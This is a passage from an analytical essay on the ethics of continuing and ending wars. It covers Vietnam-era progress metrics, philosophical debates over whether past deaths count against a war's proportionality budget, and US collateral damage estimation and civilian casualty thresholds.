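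The counts were also unreliable. Units often could not search the ground after a fight, and an officer's reputation could depend on his total. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the US Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta but captured only 748 weapons. The army's inspector general later concluded that the operation might have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. If many of the reported dead were civilians, headquarters was treating deaths that counted against the war as evidence of success.

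Accurate counting would not have solved the whole problem, because American leaders could not have learned from the number of enemy dead how many losses the North was willing to bear. Renic says these leaders relied on statistics that were often irrelevant as well as inaccurate, and dismissed the importance of Vietnamese history and culture. He also blames a narrow theory of victory in which commanders treated enemy deaths as the goal.

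### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which the Americans introduced in 1967, came closer to measuring their goal of South Vietnamese government control over the countryside. Every month, American district advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets on eighteen indicators, half of them about security and half about development. The grades ran from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate V for hamlets under communist control. Headquarters counted everyone living in A, B and C hamlets as relatively secure.

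An adviser might be responsible for dozens of hamlets, too many to inspect in a month. He often depended on an interpreter and on local officials who had reasons to report good news, and a run of falling grades could reflect badly on his work. In 1970 the Americans revised the system so that advisers answered specific questions and a computer worked out the grades. This left less room for optimistic grading, but it did not help an adviser who had never visited the hamlet.

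The system rated about two thirds of the population as living in relatively secure areas at the end of 1967, about 60 per cent after the Tet Offensive and more than 90 per cent by the early 1970s. Some of this improvement was probably real. But a hamlet could be quiet because its people supported the government, because American troops were nearby, or because the communists had no reason to fight there. The grades also could not show whether the South Vietnamese army would hold out alone against a conventional invasion like the one that won the war for the North in 1975.

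In *No Sure Victory* (2011), the military historian Gregory Daddis argues that the US Army's difficulties in measuring progress in Vietnam went well beyond the body count. Headquarters collected huge amounts of data without settling which indicators showed progress towards its aims. With so many figures, an official who wanted to report progress could usually find one that was improving.

### What would have shown failure sooner

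Westmoreland would have learned more from a few months of figures on who fired first than from years of body counts. Pentagon analysts noticed by 1967 that communist forces started most of the fighting. An enemy who chooses when to fight can also fight less when his losses become too heavy, so Westmoreland's strategy could fail however many men his units killed.

Comparing the number of bodies reported with the number of weapons captured would have shown where the body counts were least believable. Headquarters could also have picked some hamlets at random, moved the American troops out of them, and checked three months later whether the village chief still slept at home. That would have tested whether the government could keep control by itself, though at some risk to the villagers.

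Any of these tests can mislead. An enemy who starts fewer fights may be running out of men or preparing an offensive. A staff should therefore say in advance which result would count as failure. Otherwise it can explain a lull as exhaustion and an offensive as desperation, and nothing the enemy does will count against its strategy.

### When a just war becomes unjust

If the evidence shows that a war is failing, it may be wrong to continue even though it was right to start. In *Ending Wars*, Moellendorf (2015) uses *jus ex bello* to mean the principles that govern whether and how to end a war. He describes a country that justly invades another to shut down terrorist camps. Ten years later the camps are gone, but an insurgency controls large areas, thousands of people have died, and nobody has a credible plan for victory. The justification for invading does not settle whether the country may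 go on fighting.

Moellendorf thinks the reverse can also happen. If the same country had invaded without trying hard enough to negotiate, the war would have been unnecessary at the start. But negotiation might no longer be possible, and withdrawal might leave the terrorists stronger than before.

The philosopher David Rodin disagrees about this second case, which he compares to dangling someone out of a window. A man who repents but is too weak to pull his victim in must not let go, yet Rodin thinks the dangling is still wrong. Moellendorf replies that once the man is holding on in order to save the victim, he is doing something different, and it isn't wrong. Both agree that the man must hold on, so a government could follow the same advice from either of them.

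In *War Exit*, Fabre (2014) proposes that a country that can achieve only part of its original aim may keep fighting if that part alone would have justified going to war. Suppose a country under invasion can no longer recover all its territory but can still recover 90 per cent. It may continue if it would have been justified in going to war for that 90 per cent alone. If it could gain only a few villages, for which it would not have been justified in starting a war, it should normally stop.

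### Nine thousand deaths, and three thousand more

Suppose a government correctly judges that a just aim justifies at most 10,000 innocent deaths, and its staff expect to achieve it with fewer. After 9,000 deaths it has gained nothing, and the staff now forecast that success will take 3,000 more. If the limit applies to the whole war, the government has to stop, because the total would be 12,000. If only future deaths count, it may continue, because 3,000 is below 10,000.

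The philosopher Victor Tadros distinguishes four views about cases like this. On the Quota view, past deaths count fully against the budget. On the Prospect view they count for nothing, and on the Discount view they count for something in between. On the Addition view, past deaths are a reason to continue. Uzan (2020), in *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence*, puts all four into one formula:

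remaining budget = original budget − (past deaths × the weight of each past death)

The weight is 100 per cent for Quota, zero for Prospect, and negative for Addition. The table applies the formula to the example. The last column shows when the government would stop if every attempt failed and killed 3,000 people, and the staff gave the same forecast each time.

| Weight of a past death | Budget left after 9,000 deaths | May the government continue? | Deaths when it has to stop |
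|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Quota) | 1,000 | No | 9,000 |
| 80% | 2,800 | No | 9,000 |
| 50% | 5,500 | Yes | 15,000 |
| 20% | 8,200 | Yes | 36,000 |
| 0% (Prospect) | 10,000 | Yes | No limit |

On the Prospect view, the government was entitled to approve each of the four attempts, even though all four failed and brought the total to 21,000, more than twice what the aim was worth.

The example assumes that the first 9,000 deaths achieved nothing. If they had secured most of the aim, less would be left to gain, and the government could not justify further deaths by the value of the whole aim. For example, if it had already secured four fifths of the aim and the last fifth was worth only 2,000 lives, it would have to stop on either view. This is one reason a government needs reliable measures of progress before it can apply any of these views.

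### For and against a fixed budget

Moellendorf and Fabre defend the fixed budget. Moellendorf's main argument is that a just aim has limited value. If only future deaths count, a government never has to stop, however many people have died, as long as each new round of killing seems worthwhile by itself. On that view, people who criticised the war in Afghanistan for its accumulated losses would also have misunderstood proportionality. Moellendorf says they may have been wrong about that war, but their complaint made sense.

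Fabre adds that ignoring past deaths is unfair to two groups. The first is the 9,000 people already killed, whose deaths counted against the war before it began but no longer count. The second is the people whose deaths would raise the total from 10,000 to 12,000. The original limit protected them, because 12,000 deaths would have been disproportionate, and a new calculation removes that protection.

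The budget is a maximum, and a government may not kill more people just because it has budget left. Moellendorf imagines a war that is half finished after a fifth of the deaths its budget allows. If the second half is expected to be no harder than the first, a strategy that used up the rest of the budget would kill people unnecessarily.

A fixed budget seems too strict when success is close. Suppose 10,000 people have died and one more death would achieve the aim. McMahan (2015), in *Proportionality and Time*, finds it hard to believe that the government must stop. Lazar (2018), in *Moral Sunk Costs*, reports Moellendorf's reply that in such cases we should reconsider whether the original limit was slightly too low. Lazar points out that the government could need one more death again, and then another. Either Moellendorf keeps raising the limit until it no longer limits anything, or he eventually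 has to refuse to accept one more death for a great good.

### Why only the future might count

McMahan was attracted to the fixed budget until Tadros's arguments changed his mind. In his example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. We assume that she may kill up to two people to save the five, but no more. She pulls the switch, but an unforeseeable fault kills two people nearby without diverting the trolley. She repairs the switch in time to try again. If she diverts the trolley, she will have killed three people in all, but McMahan thinks she should do so because her choice is now between one death and five.

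Moellendorf thinks this example assumes what McMahan needs to prove. One could also describe her choice as either killing two people and letting five die, or killing three and saving five. If killing three to save five is disproportionate, she should leave the switch alone.

McMahan's second argument is harder to answer. Suppose the first country gives up, and another country with the same just aim takes over and achieves it with 500 further deaths. It seems odd to forbid the second country to fight because of deaths that the first one caused. But if the second country may fight, McMahan sees no good reason why the first may not achieve the same aim with the same number of further deaths.

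Rodin reaches a similar practical conclusion but denies that it makes the war proportionate. *The War Trap* (Rodin 2015) describes a "sunk-cost dilemma", in which an agent may contribute to a project that is unjust as a whole because the contribution is justified when one considers only what lies ahead. If we count the aim as worth 10,000 lives, stopping now leaves a net loss of 9,000. Continuing and succeeding leaves a net loss of 2,000, because 12,000 people will have died for it. Both results are bad, but continuing and succeeding is less bad. The past deaths count equally in both results, so they don't affect the comparison.

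McMahan counts Rodin's view as intermediate, while Lazar and Uzan classify it as purely forward-looking. In this example Rodin would allow the government to continue, as McMahan would. The main difference is that Rodin would still have the government admit that the war as a whole was wrong.

### When the forecast keeps failing

McMahan has two replies to the worry that a war might never have to stop. His theoretical reply is that continuing can be right, however many attempts have failed. He imagines a government that can try to save a life for a penny, with a 99.99 per cent chance of success each time. By extraordinary bad luck, it has failed ten billion times and spent 100 million dollars, far more than it should spend on one life. If the next attempt still has the same chance of success, the government should spend the penny.

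The practical reply is that a government whose forecasts keep failing is almost certainly incompetent or biased, and should trust its next forecast less. If an attempt will kill 3,000 people and the aim is worth 10,000 lives, the attempt is justified only if it has at least a 30 per cent chance of success. Suppose that after the first 9,000 deaths the leaders think there is a 90 per cent chance that their staff understand the war and a 10 per cent chance that it is unwinnable. If the staff do understand it, each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success. On these estimates, the next attempt has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding.

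If that attempt fails, the chance that the next one will succeed falls to about 43 per cent, and the leaders may try again. After a second failure it falls to about 7 per cent, and they have to stop. The war ends after 15,000 deaths instead of 21,000, although the leaders never counted past deaths against continuing and used the failures only as evidence of how likely the next attempt was to succeed.

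Uzan also points out that long runs of genuine bad luck are rare. If each attempt kills 3,000 people and has an even chance of success, leaders who persist until they succeed will cause 6,000 further deaths on average. Only one such war in sixteen will begin with four failures. He thinks the main danger is that leaders will exaggerate their chances. He also thinks a fixed budget is open to similar abuse, because a leader who says the cause is worth almost any sacrifice can set the budget so high that it never forces them to stop.

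These replies largely answer the theoretical objection, but they depend on leaders learning from failure. In Vietnam, officials had indicators that could make failure look like progress. A view that permits continuing a war whenever the forecast is favourable relies most on leaders' judgement when they have the most reason to deceive themselves. This is a strong argument for controls on how governments make and renew forecasts, even if McMahan is right about which deaths should count.

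### Letting past deaths count for something

Lazar defends the Discount view. He thinks there are two kinds of reason to save people. One is that their lives are good, which does not change however many others have died. The other is that they have a claim to our help, which he thinks weakens as others die for their sake.

Lazar gives several arguments for this. Someone who has already made two serious attempts to rescue five people has shown them respect and given them a fair chance. After six people have died for the five, the five could not give up as much for others, even in principle, because they have only five lives. He also imagines a choice between saving two groups of five. Three people have already died in attempts to save one group, and nobody has tried to save the other. He thinks the group nobody has tried to save has the stronger claim.

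On this view, the second country must still take earlier deaths into account, because people have already died for those it wants to protect. It may seem absurd that a rescuer arriving at the trolley should first ask how many times someone has already pulled the switch. Lazar replies that claims often depend on history, as they do when someone has made a promise.

The main difficulty is that Lazar does not say how much a past death should count. In the table, the war stops after 15,000 deaths if past deaths count at 50 per cent, and after 36,000 if they count at 20 per cent. Lazar suspects that the claims weaken slowly, which suggests a low figure. Under Uzan's formula, any weight above zero means the budget eventually runs out, and a government would again have to refuse one more death for a great good. Lazar avoids this by setting a minimum below which the reason to help never falls. His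 view fits more of our judgements than either extreme, but a cabinet could not use it without choosing a number that nobody knows how to justify.

Past harm may also matter when the same people would suffer again. In *Israel, Hamas, and “Blowback”*, the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward argues that to judge how bad a further harm would be for an innocent person, we sometimes need to know what that person has already suffered and whether we are responsible for it. Shelling a town for the fifth time may then be worse than shelling another town for the first time, even if each attack would kill the same number of people.

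### Whether victory redeems the dead

Leaders often argue that stopping would mean soldiers had died in vain. McMahan thinks politicians misuse this idea, but he finds some truth in it. In his view, achieving the aim can partly redeem a soldier's death by giving it a meaning it would otherwise lack, though the death is no smaller a loss. His example is the Gettysburg Address, in which Lincoln asked the living to finish the work of those who had died.

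Fabre replies that redeeming the dead must justify killing either by itself or only when the original aim also does. In the first case, soldiers could justifiably kill people who were no longer threatening anyone. In the second, redemption adds nothing to the justification. McMahan could answer that redemption might add to the value of an aim that already justifies fighting. But according to Uzan, McMahan does not think redemption can justify killing civilians or sending more of one's own soldiers to die, at least when they are fighting justly. It is hard to see how comforting one soldier's parents could justify the death of another soldier whose parents will need the same comfort.

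### How to stop

A government that decides to stop still has to choose how. Fabre thinks that if a country with a just cause can't win but is still the stronger side, it may offer terms instead of surrendering. It should be willing to accept less than it is owed in return for a lasting peace, for example by giving up some territory. It does not have to accept a peace that would expose its people to mass killing, enslavement or a ruthless dictatorship.

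Moellendorf says a government fighting an unjust war should end it as quickly as is reasonably possible, while limiting the harm of withdrawal and pursuing whatever is just in its cause as it leaves. Preventing gross violations of human rights may justify some delay. He also thinks the government should negotiate in good faith, because an enemy who expects to be cheated will have no reason to negotiate. It should not claim territory merely because its army has captured it. Rodin objects that this principle would make meaningful negotiation impossible, since what each side can demand always depends partly on what it has won.

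### Setting the conditions in advance

A government can protect itself against its own optimism without settling how much past deaths count. Uzan argues that leaders who have used up their original budget must find out why the estimate was wrong before they consider going on. If 10,000 deaths have achieved only a tenth of the aim, bad luck is one explanation, but the whole aim may really cost 100,000. A procedure based on this duty could have four steps:

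1. Before the war, the government writes down its aim, the most innocent deaths it would accept, and the results that would show the strategy was failing. In Vietnam, one such result might have been that after a year the enemy still started most of the fights.
2. Each major operation has a dated forecast that someone can check. For example, the staff might give an 80 per cent chance that the army will hold the river crossings by 1 June at a cost of no more than 3,000 lives.
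3. When the date arrives, people who did not make the forecast compare it with what happened. They can see the original reports as well as the summaries, and their careers do not depend on the commander.
4. If the war has reached one of the conditions for stopping, the government starts to end it unless the people who authorised the war decide again to continue. They have to explain the failed forecast, adjust the next one for the size of the error, and set a new date.

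In the example, the forecast of 3,000 would trigger a review because it would take the total past 10,000. The reviewers would ask why the staff had expected to succeed with a lower total. If they found a specific cause that would not recur, such as freak weather, the government might reasonably approve a third attempt, but a fourth would be much harder to justify.

### The case against binding oneself

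An enemy who learned the limit would know how long he had to hold out. Uzan makes this point about a fixed budget that also covers the invader's own soldiers. If the defender had to stop after killing 10,000 of them, the invader could take the territory by accepting that many deaths. Any fixed total has a similar problem. The government could keep its conditions secret from the public and show them to a parliamentary committee, but a secret limit is easier to ignore.

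Circumstances may also change in ways the original conditions did not allow for. If the enemy begins massacring civilians, there may be a new just cause that warrants more deaths than the old one. A government that withdrew at 10,000 deaths because it had promised to would then be following the judgement of people who knew less than it does. Uzan compares a strict budget to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. Odysseus knew what the danger was and when it would pass, whereas a government usually knows neither.

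For these reasons, the conditions should trigger a new decision rather than an automatic withdrawal. This keeps the flexibility that prudence requires, but it also lets leaders continue a war they should end. They might even prepare to do so from the beginning. McMahan considers whether it is bad faith for a government to set a limit while making plans to exceed it. He thinks such plans can be sensible if the government is very unlikely to need them. If it expects to need them, it should not start the war.

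Lazar thinks leaders should ask themselves, before starting a war, whether they would give up when they should. Many people treat what they have already lost as a reason to continue, and leaders who know they would do this have a reason not to start.

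## Damage estimates, casualty thresholds and levels of authority

A government may review its war only a few times a year, but an air headquarters may decide on dozens of strikes in a day. No commander can personally identify every target, study the buildings around it and forecast how many civilians will die. Armed forces therefore divide the decision among analysts, lawyers and several ranks of commander. The United States has released enough of its procedures for outsiders to follow most of the process.

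### From nomination to approval

Suppose an analyst thinks the enemy is assembling rockets in a workshop on the edge of a town. She opens an electronic folder on the workshop to nominate it as a target. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that software now recommends some targets too. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the US manual requires commanders who select targets to ask how the loss of a target would affect the enemy's capability and how the enemy would probably react. To answer the second question, commanders need the kind of forecast that makes escalation so hard to judge.

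Intelligence agencies then check the nomination. They accept the folder only if it already has basic entries on collateral damage and on intelligence gain and loss, which covers the intelligence the headquarters would lose by destroying a place it could have watched. Staff also compare the target with a no-strike list of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and places of worship.

Next, a damage analyst estimates the harm to civilians, a legal adviser reviews the plan, and a commander with enough authority approves or rejects it. After the strike, staff assess whether it destroyed the workshop and investigate any reports of civilian deaths.

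The fullest public account of the damage estimate is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US forces. It reduces the decision to five questions, which in plain terms are:

1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still accomplish the mission?
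4. If not, how many civilian casualties do we expect?
5. Would that harm be excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

An analyst can do most of the work on the first four questions. The fifth combines the moral and legal weighing of the attack with an administrative check on who may approve it. The instruction's chapter on casualty estimates includes only the administrative half of this question, although it restates the legal rule separately. A busy staff could easily start to treat the administrative check as answering both halves.

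The armed forces have replaced the 2015 edition at least twice. The edition in use in 2026 dates from 31 July 2024, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The school still teaches the same five levels of analysis, so the basic method has probably not changed, but the tables and the rules for referring strikes to higher authority may be different. Its reading list also includes the joint targeting manual but gives no date for the edition students use. The 2018 revision of that manual is now public (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018).

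### How analysts estimate the harm

At each level, the analyst draws a boundary around the target to mark the area where a weapon could do unacceptable harm. If nothing civilian lies inside it, she rates the strike "low" and stops. Otherwise she goes on to the next level, where more detailed information usually allows a tighter boundary.

The first level uses one distance, large enough for any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. The second level sets the distance for a class of weapon, and the third for a particular weapon and fuze. At all three levels, a person standing unprotected in the open at that distance would have less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. The fourth level accounts for the strength of nearby buildings. It normally requires the bomb to explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.

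Only the fifth level counts people, using this formula:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose a four-storey block of flats stands near the workshop. Each floor measures 100 by 50 feet, so the total floor area is 20,000 square feet, of which a quarter, or 5,000 square feet, lies inside the boundary. The assumed density in the region's table is 6 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day. The casualty factor is 0.25 because the block reaches only into the outer half of the danger area. The estimate is therefore 5 × 6 × 0.25 = 7.5 casualties at night and 5 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.5 by day, which the analyst rounds up to 8 and 3.

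The casualty factor can only be 0.25 or 1. If a corner of the block reached into the inner half of the danger area, the factor would be 1 and the night estimate would jump to 30, though the real danger would hardly have changed. Planners therefore have a good reason to move the aim point a few feet away from the flats, but anyone who wants the strike also has a reason to overestimate the distance between them.

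The result also depends heavily on the occupancy table. If families from the front line had moved in with relatives, there might be 12 people per 1,000 square feet at night, and the estimate should be 15.

The formula leaves out weapons that malfunction, passers-by whose presence nobody could predict, and secondary explosions, such as rockets in the workshop blowing up. It also assumes that the analysts have identified the target correctly, so a correct calculation for the workshop would be useless if the building were a bakery. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification.

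The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge these limits. They tell analysts never to present the estimate as a precise count and tell commanders that it is only one input to the decision. When time is short, aircrew or forward observers may make a quicker estimate, which the instruction calls a "degraded mode". Tank guns and the smaller direct-fire weapons on aircraft don't require a formal estimate.

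### How the estimates compare with the deaths

On 17 March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq. According to a Pentagon report described in Defense Daily, the delayed-fuze bomb killed the snipers but also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike didn't know civilians were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days beforehand.

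The estimate failed because nobody had an accurate count of the people in the building and the method doesn't include secondary explosions. Measuring how often such errors happen would require comparing predicted and actual deaths over many strikes, not just this one.

The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to produce such statistics for a particular estimating tool, because many other things affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying the statistics were both practical and necessary because predicted and actual harm had been found to differ. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, said the military never checks its predictions against actual deaths because it stopped ground investigations in 2015. He also recalled using old census figures to plan strikes on Iraq in 2003.

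Lewis has the better argument. Because many things affect the number of deaths, a useful comparison of predicted and actual deaths needs many strikes. If analysts had predicted 100 deaths across fifty strikes and investigators later found 250, the military would know that its estimates were too low, even if it couldn't yet say why. If investigators found 40, the military would know that its estimates were too high and could approve some strikes it now rejects. Chapa argues that armed forces have a duty to improve their predictions, which seems to require at least this comparison.

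The best public evidence about targeting errors comes from more than 1,300 of the US military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. In *“Mistakes” in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) group these errors into misidentified targets, undetected civilians, secondary explosions, civilians who arrived after the weapon was released, and faulty judgements of proportionality. They argue that errors are much more common than people generally acknowledge, and that some are predictable. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul hit a car that the military believed was carrying explosives for Islamic State's Afghan branch. The strike killed the driver, who worked for an American charity, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

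One weakness of civilian casualty assessments is that the unit that ordered a strike may also assess the casualties, as happened after a 2019 strike in Syria that killed dozens of women and children. Records of these assessments can reveal causes of error, but they can't provide a reliable error rate.

### What the lawyer decides

A legal adviser tells the commander what the law permits, and the commander makes the decision. The First Additional Protocol requires states to make such advisers available. In practice, a commander may find it hard to overrule a lawyer who says no.

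On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car in Kandahar. Peter Gersten, an air force officer who ran the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida objected that four civilians were standing near Omar. Gersten thought they were bodyguards but couldn't prove it. The general in charge held fire, and Omar drove away.

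On this account, the lawyer did much more than explain the law. Whether the four men were bodyguards was a question for intelligence analysts. Even if they were civilians, the law did not automatically forbid the attack, and it was the commander's job to judge whether four deaths would be excessive in relation to the chance of killing Omar. The legal question was how the rules applied when nobody could be sure who the men were. Omar went on to lead an insurgency for years, as Gersten points out, but that doesn't show that the advice was wrong on the evidence available that day.

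### Setting a limit in advance

Central Command held a conference a few months later to agree on limits for civilian deaths in advance. Gersten says the purpose was to deal with lawyers and other "second guessers". A commander who counted four people near a target could say "I'm in" if the president had already accepted a limit of six civilian deaths.

The military called this limit the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected casualties above which a commander had to refer a strike to higher authority. WBUR (2016) describes it as covering civilians killed or injured, though officers often talk about it in terms of deaths. Under the 2015 instruction, the regional commander set the number if the defence secretary or the president had not. A strike above it needed approval from the defence secretary or the president unless they had delegated that power. An analyst could sometimes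 avoid a referral by restricting the time of the attack. With a threshold of 5, for example, she could rate the strike on the workshop "low" by limiting it to daytime.

A threshold is therefore a senior commander's judgement about a whole class of strikes, made before anyone knows the details of a particular one, and other people then apply it. It determines who decides, but a strike below it can still be disproportionate. If the threshold is 10, an attack that would kill 8 civilians to destroy an empty shed is still wrong, while an attack expected to kill 15 may be justified if someone with the authority to approve it agrees.

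The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30, according to Defense Daily. It later varied with the target. Gersten recalls that it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander, and says zero was normal for a long time. An official report on a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, recorded the standard as "NCV = 0" and found that the strike had violated it, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*.

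From autumn 2015 the Pentagon let the general running the campaign against Islamic State approve riskier strikes, which Central Command had previously decided on. Officials quoted anonymously in Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) describe a sliding scale of permitted civilian casualties that depended on the target's value and location. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (March 2017) put the threshold for Afghanistan at zero and said it was different in Iraq and Syria. The article attributes the zero threshold to politics, because civilian deaths in American airstrikes damaged relations with the Afghan government. If that is right, the thresholds did not depend only on how many deaths a target was judged to be worth.

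In 2018 the Pentagon removed thresholds from its doctrine. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "either effective or useful".

### Forty strikes without a referral

Suppose the threshold for referring a strike to a higher commander is 10 expected civilian deaths. A headquarters could carry out 40 strikes, each expected to kill 8 civilians, without referring any of them, although the expected total is 320 deaths. A single strike expected to kill 12 would have to be referred.

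The 320 deaths may be justified. If each strike prevents 20 other deaths, the campaign prevents 800, and each strike would be proportionate even if the deaths it caused counted double. But destroying the fortieth workshop may prevent fewer deaths than destroying the first, because by then the enemy may have run out of rockets or learned to build them elsewhere. Someone has to review the whole campaign to notice this, and the threshold never triggers such a review.

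Errors in the estimates can also add up. If they are random, some strikes will kill more people than expected and others fewer, and the total may still be about right. If the figures in the occupancy table are half what they should be, each of the 40 strikes will kill about 16 people, about 640 in total. All of them should have been referred to a higher commander, but none will have been because the estimates were too low.

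A second limit, on the running total of expected deaths, would help. If a headquarters had to refer any strike that took the total past 100, it would have to refer the thirteenth, which would bring the total to 104. The higher commander could then ask what the first twelve strikes had achieved and how many people they had actually killed.

### The case for thresholds

The most obvious benefit of a casualty threshold is consistency. Officers refer the same strikes to a higher authority even if they disagree about how many deaths a target is worth, as they clearly did in the experiment by Statman and his colleagues. A threshold also saves time, because an officer whose estimate is well below it needn't wait hours for a meeting while the target leaves.

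Thresholds can restrain subordinates too. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily that lower thresholds lead to fewer civilian casualties. He thinks senior leaders send a clear message by setting a low number, especially to people who fight from the air and never meet the population below. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch values thresholds because they force a discussion of what harm is acceptable. Human rights advocates thus came to defend a device that, on Gersten's account, officers had invented to silence objections.

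Woods's claim is plausible but hard to test, because commanders may get more latitude just as the fighting moves into a crowded city, where more civilians would die under any rule. A partly declassified report, summarised in The Cipher Brief's *After Israel’s Retaliation Against Iran, What Comes Next?*, found that delegating the authority to strike was not a major factor in the rise in civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. This is some evidence against the view that delegation caused the rise. But the report relied on confirmed casualties, so if investigators missed many deaths, it could also have missed the effect of delegation.

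### The case against thresholds

Planners can come to treat a casualty threshold as an allowance. Suppose a planner could attack the workshop now and probably kill 8 people, or wait a day and probably kill 2. Her duty to take precautions favours waiting. But if the threshold is 10, neither plan needs a referral, and the more harmful one may feel acceptable because it is below the limit. Gersten's example of a commander who counts four people, remembers the limit of six and says "I'm in" shows how easily this can happen.

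Referral may also add little. Gersten says that he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a threshold of 15, and that Austin told him to do what he thought best "100 times out of 100". This is one officer's recollection, and he may have asked only when the case was strong, since the prospect of waking a general probably discouraged some weak requests. But if the higher commander always hands the decision back, referral delays the strike without a second person judging it.

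A very low threshold also has drawbacks. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Defense Daily that the zero standard went far beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He has a point, since failing to strike can also lead to deaths, which the estimate doesn't include. However, under a threshold of zero, the decision on a strike that might kill civilians went to someone more senior, who could still approve it, so the harm Deptula describes depended partly on how quickly that person answered.

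Garlasco's objection is harder to answer. If nobody knows whether the estimates are accurate, a limit on estimated deaths may not limit actual deaths. He preferred what the Pentagon calls civilian harm mitigation, a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties and learning from the results.

The United States has since dismantled much of the system that was supposed to do better than the numerical limits it had given up. ProPublica's *Amid Mounting War Casualties, Pete Hegseth “Defunded and Impeded” Efforts to Protect* reports that by early 2026 the Pentagon had cut the mission by about 90 per cent, according to current and former staff. Military Times reports that in May the department's inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned personnel, ended funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting.

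### Mission command

Many armies also teach mission command, an approach that grew out of Prussian practice in the nineteenth century. A commander tells a subordinate what to achieve and why, and the subordinate decides how. This leaves the person who can see the situation to make judgements that a casualty threshold would partly fix in advance.

For example, a commander might order a battalion to stop the rockets reaching a neighbouring town by Friday, with as little harm to civilians as possible. The battalion's officers might learn that the workshop where the rockets are kept empties at noon, or that they could block the only road out of it. They might also find that the enemy moved the rockets the night before, so that destroying the building would achieve nothing. Because they know the purpose of the order, they would know to call off the attack. From a threshold alone, they would know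 only whether they needed permission to attack.

Delegating decisions to subordinates fits Aquinas's view that prudence requires knowledge of the particular case, and that subordinates need prudence of their own. But commanders who state a purpose in an order rarely specify how many civilian deaths it would justify. Two battalion commanders with the same order might accept very different levels of harm in neighbouring villages. A subordinate may also know the street well but not know that other units have already killed 300 people that month.

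The level of command at which American forces decide on strikes has risen and fallen. Gersten says that before 2001 proportionality was largely a judgement call, sometimes made by a tank crew or a fighter pilot. Drones then sent live video to distant headquarters and often gave people there time to discuss it, so senior officers and lawyers joined in decisions they would once have heard about afterwards. In 2015 and 2016, he says, generals again trusted subordinates to order strikes on the basis of their training and experience.

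A commander can combine the two approaches by giving subordinates the purpose, setting a low threshold for referral and keeping a running total for the campaign. When they refer a strike to her, she should reach her own verdict and record her reasons. She also has to tell them how many civilians their strikes killed, because an officer who never learns this can't improve his judgement, however much freedom he has to use it.

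## Whether analysis can be separated from judgement

An analyst estimates that a strike will kill 8 people, and a commander decides whether to order it. These seem to be different jobs. If they are, an army can hand the estimate to a larger staff, or to software, without delegating any of the decision. But if the analyst has to make moral choices to produce the estimate, the analyst has already made part of the commander's decision.

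### Taking advice before a war

Aquinas treats taking counsel, judging and commanding as separate acts, which suggests that different people could perform them. But he was mainly describing how one person reasons, so his account doesn't show that an organisation can divide the work.

The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who lectured on the law of war in 1539, comes closer to describing such an organisation. He denies in *The Second Relectio* that a war is just merely because the prince believes it is. Princes nearly always believe in their own cause, so if belief were enough, many wars would be just on both sides and nobody could lawfully kill in them. Vitoria says the prince has to examine the causes of the war with great care. He should consult good and wise people who speak freely and "without anger or bitterness or greed", and listen to those who think the war unfair.

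However, Vitoria expects these advisers to provide judgement as well as information. He says a king can't examine the causes of a war alone, and that the decision should depend on the judgement of many wise and upright men. Anyone admitted to the prince's council must examine the cause too. Councillors who neglect this duty share the blame for an unjust war they could have prevented. On this view, an adviser who gave accurate troop numbers but kept quiet about a cause he thought unjust would have failed the prince.

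### Prediction and judgement

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay draw a sharper line. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into four parts:

- data: information about the world;
- prediction: filling in what the data leave out, which includes recognising what something is as well as forecasting what will happen;
- judgement: deciding which outcomes are worth having, and how much they are worth;
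- action: carrying out the choice.

In a strike on a rocket workshop, the drone video is data. The estimates that the building contains rockets and that bombing it will kill 8 people are predictions. Deciding that stopping the rockets is worth 8 deaths is a judgement, and dropping the bomb is the action. Goldfarb and Lindsay admit that in real organisations these parts overlap and feed back into each other. Their "judgement" is also narrower than Aquinas's, which is a conclusion about what to do and so depends on predictions as well as values.

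They think the usefulness of a machine depends on how good the data are and how hard the judgement is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clearly defined judgement** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as when a weapon misidentifies its target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

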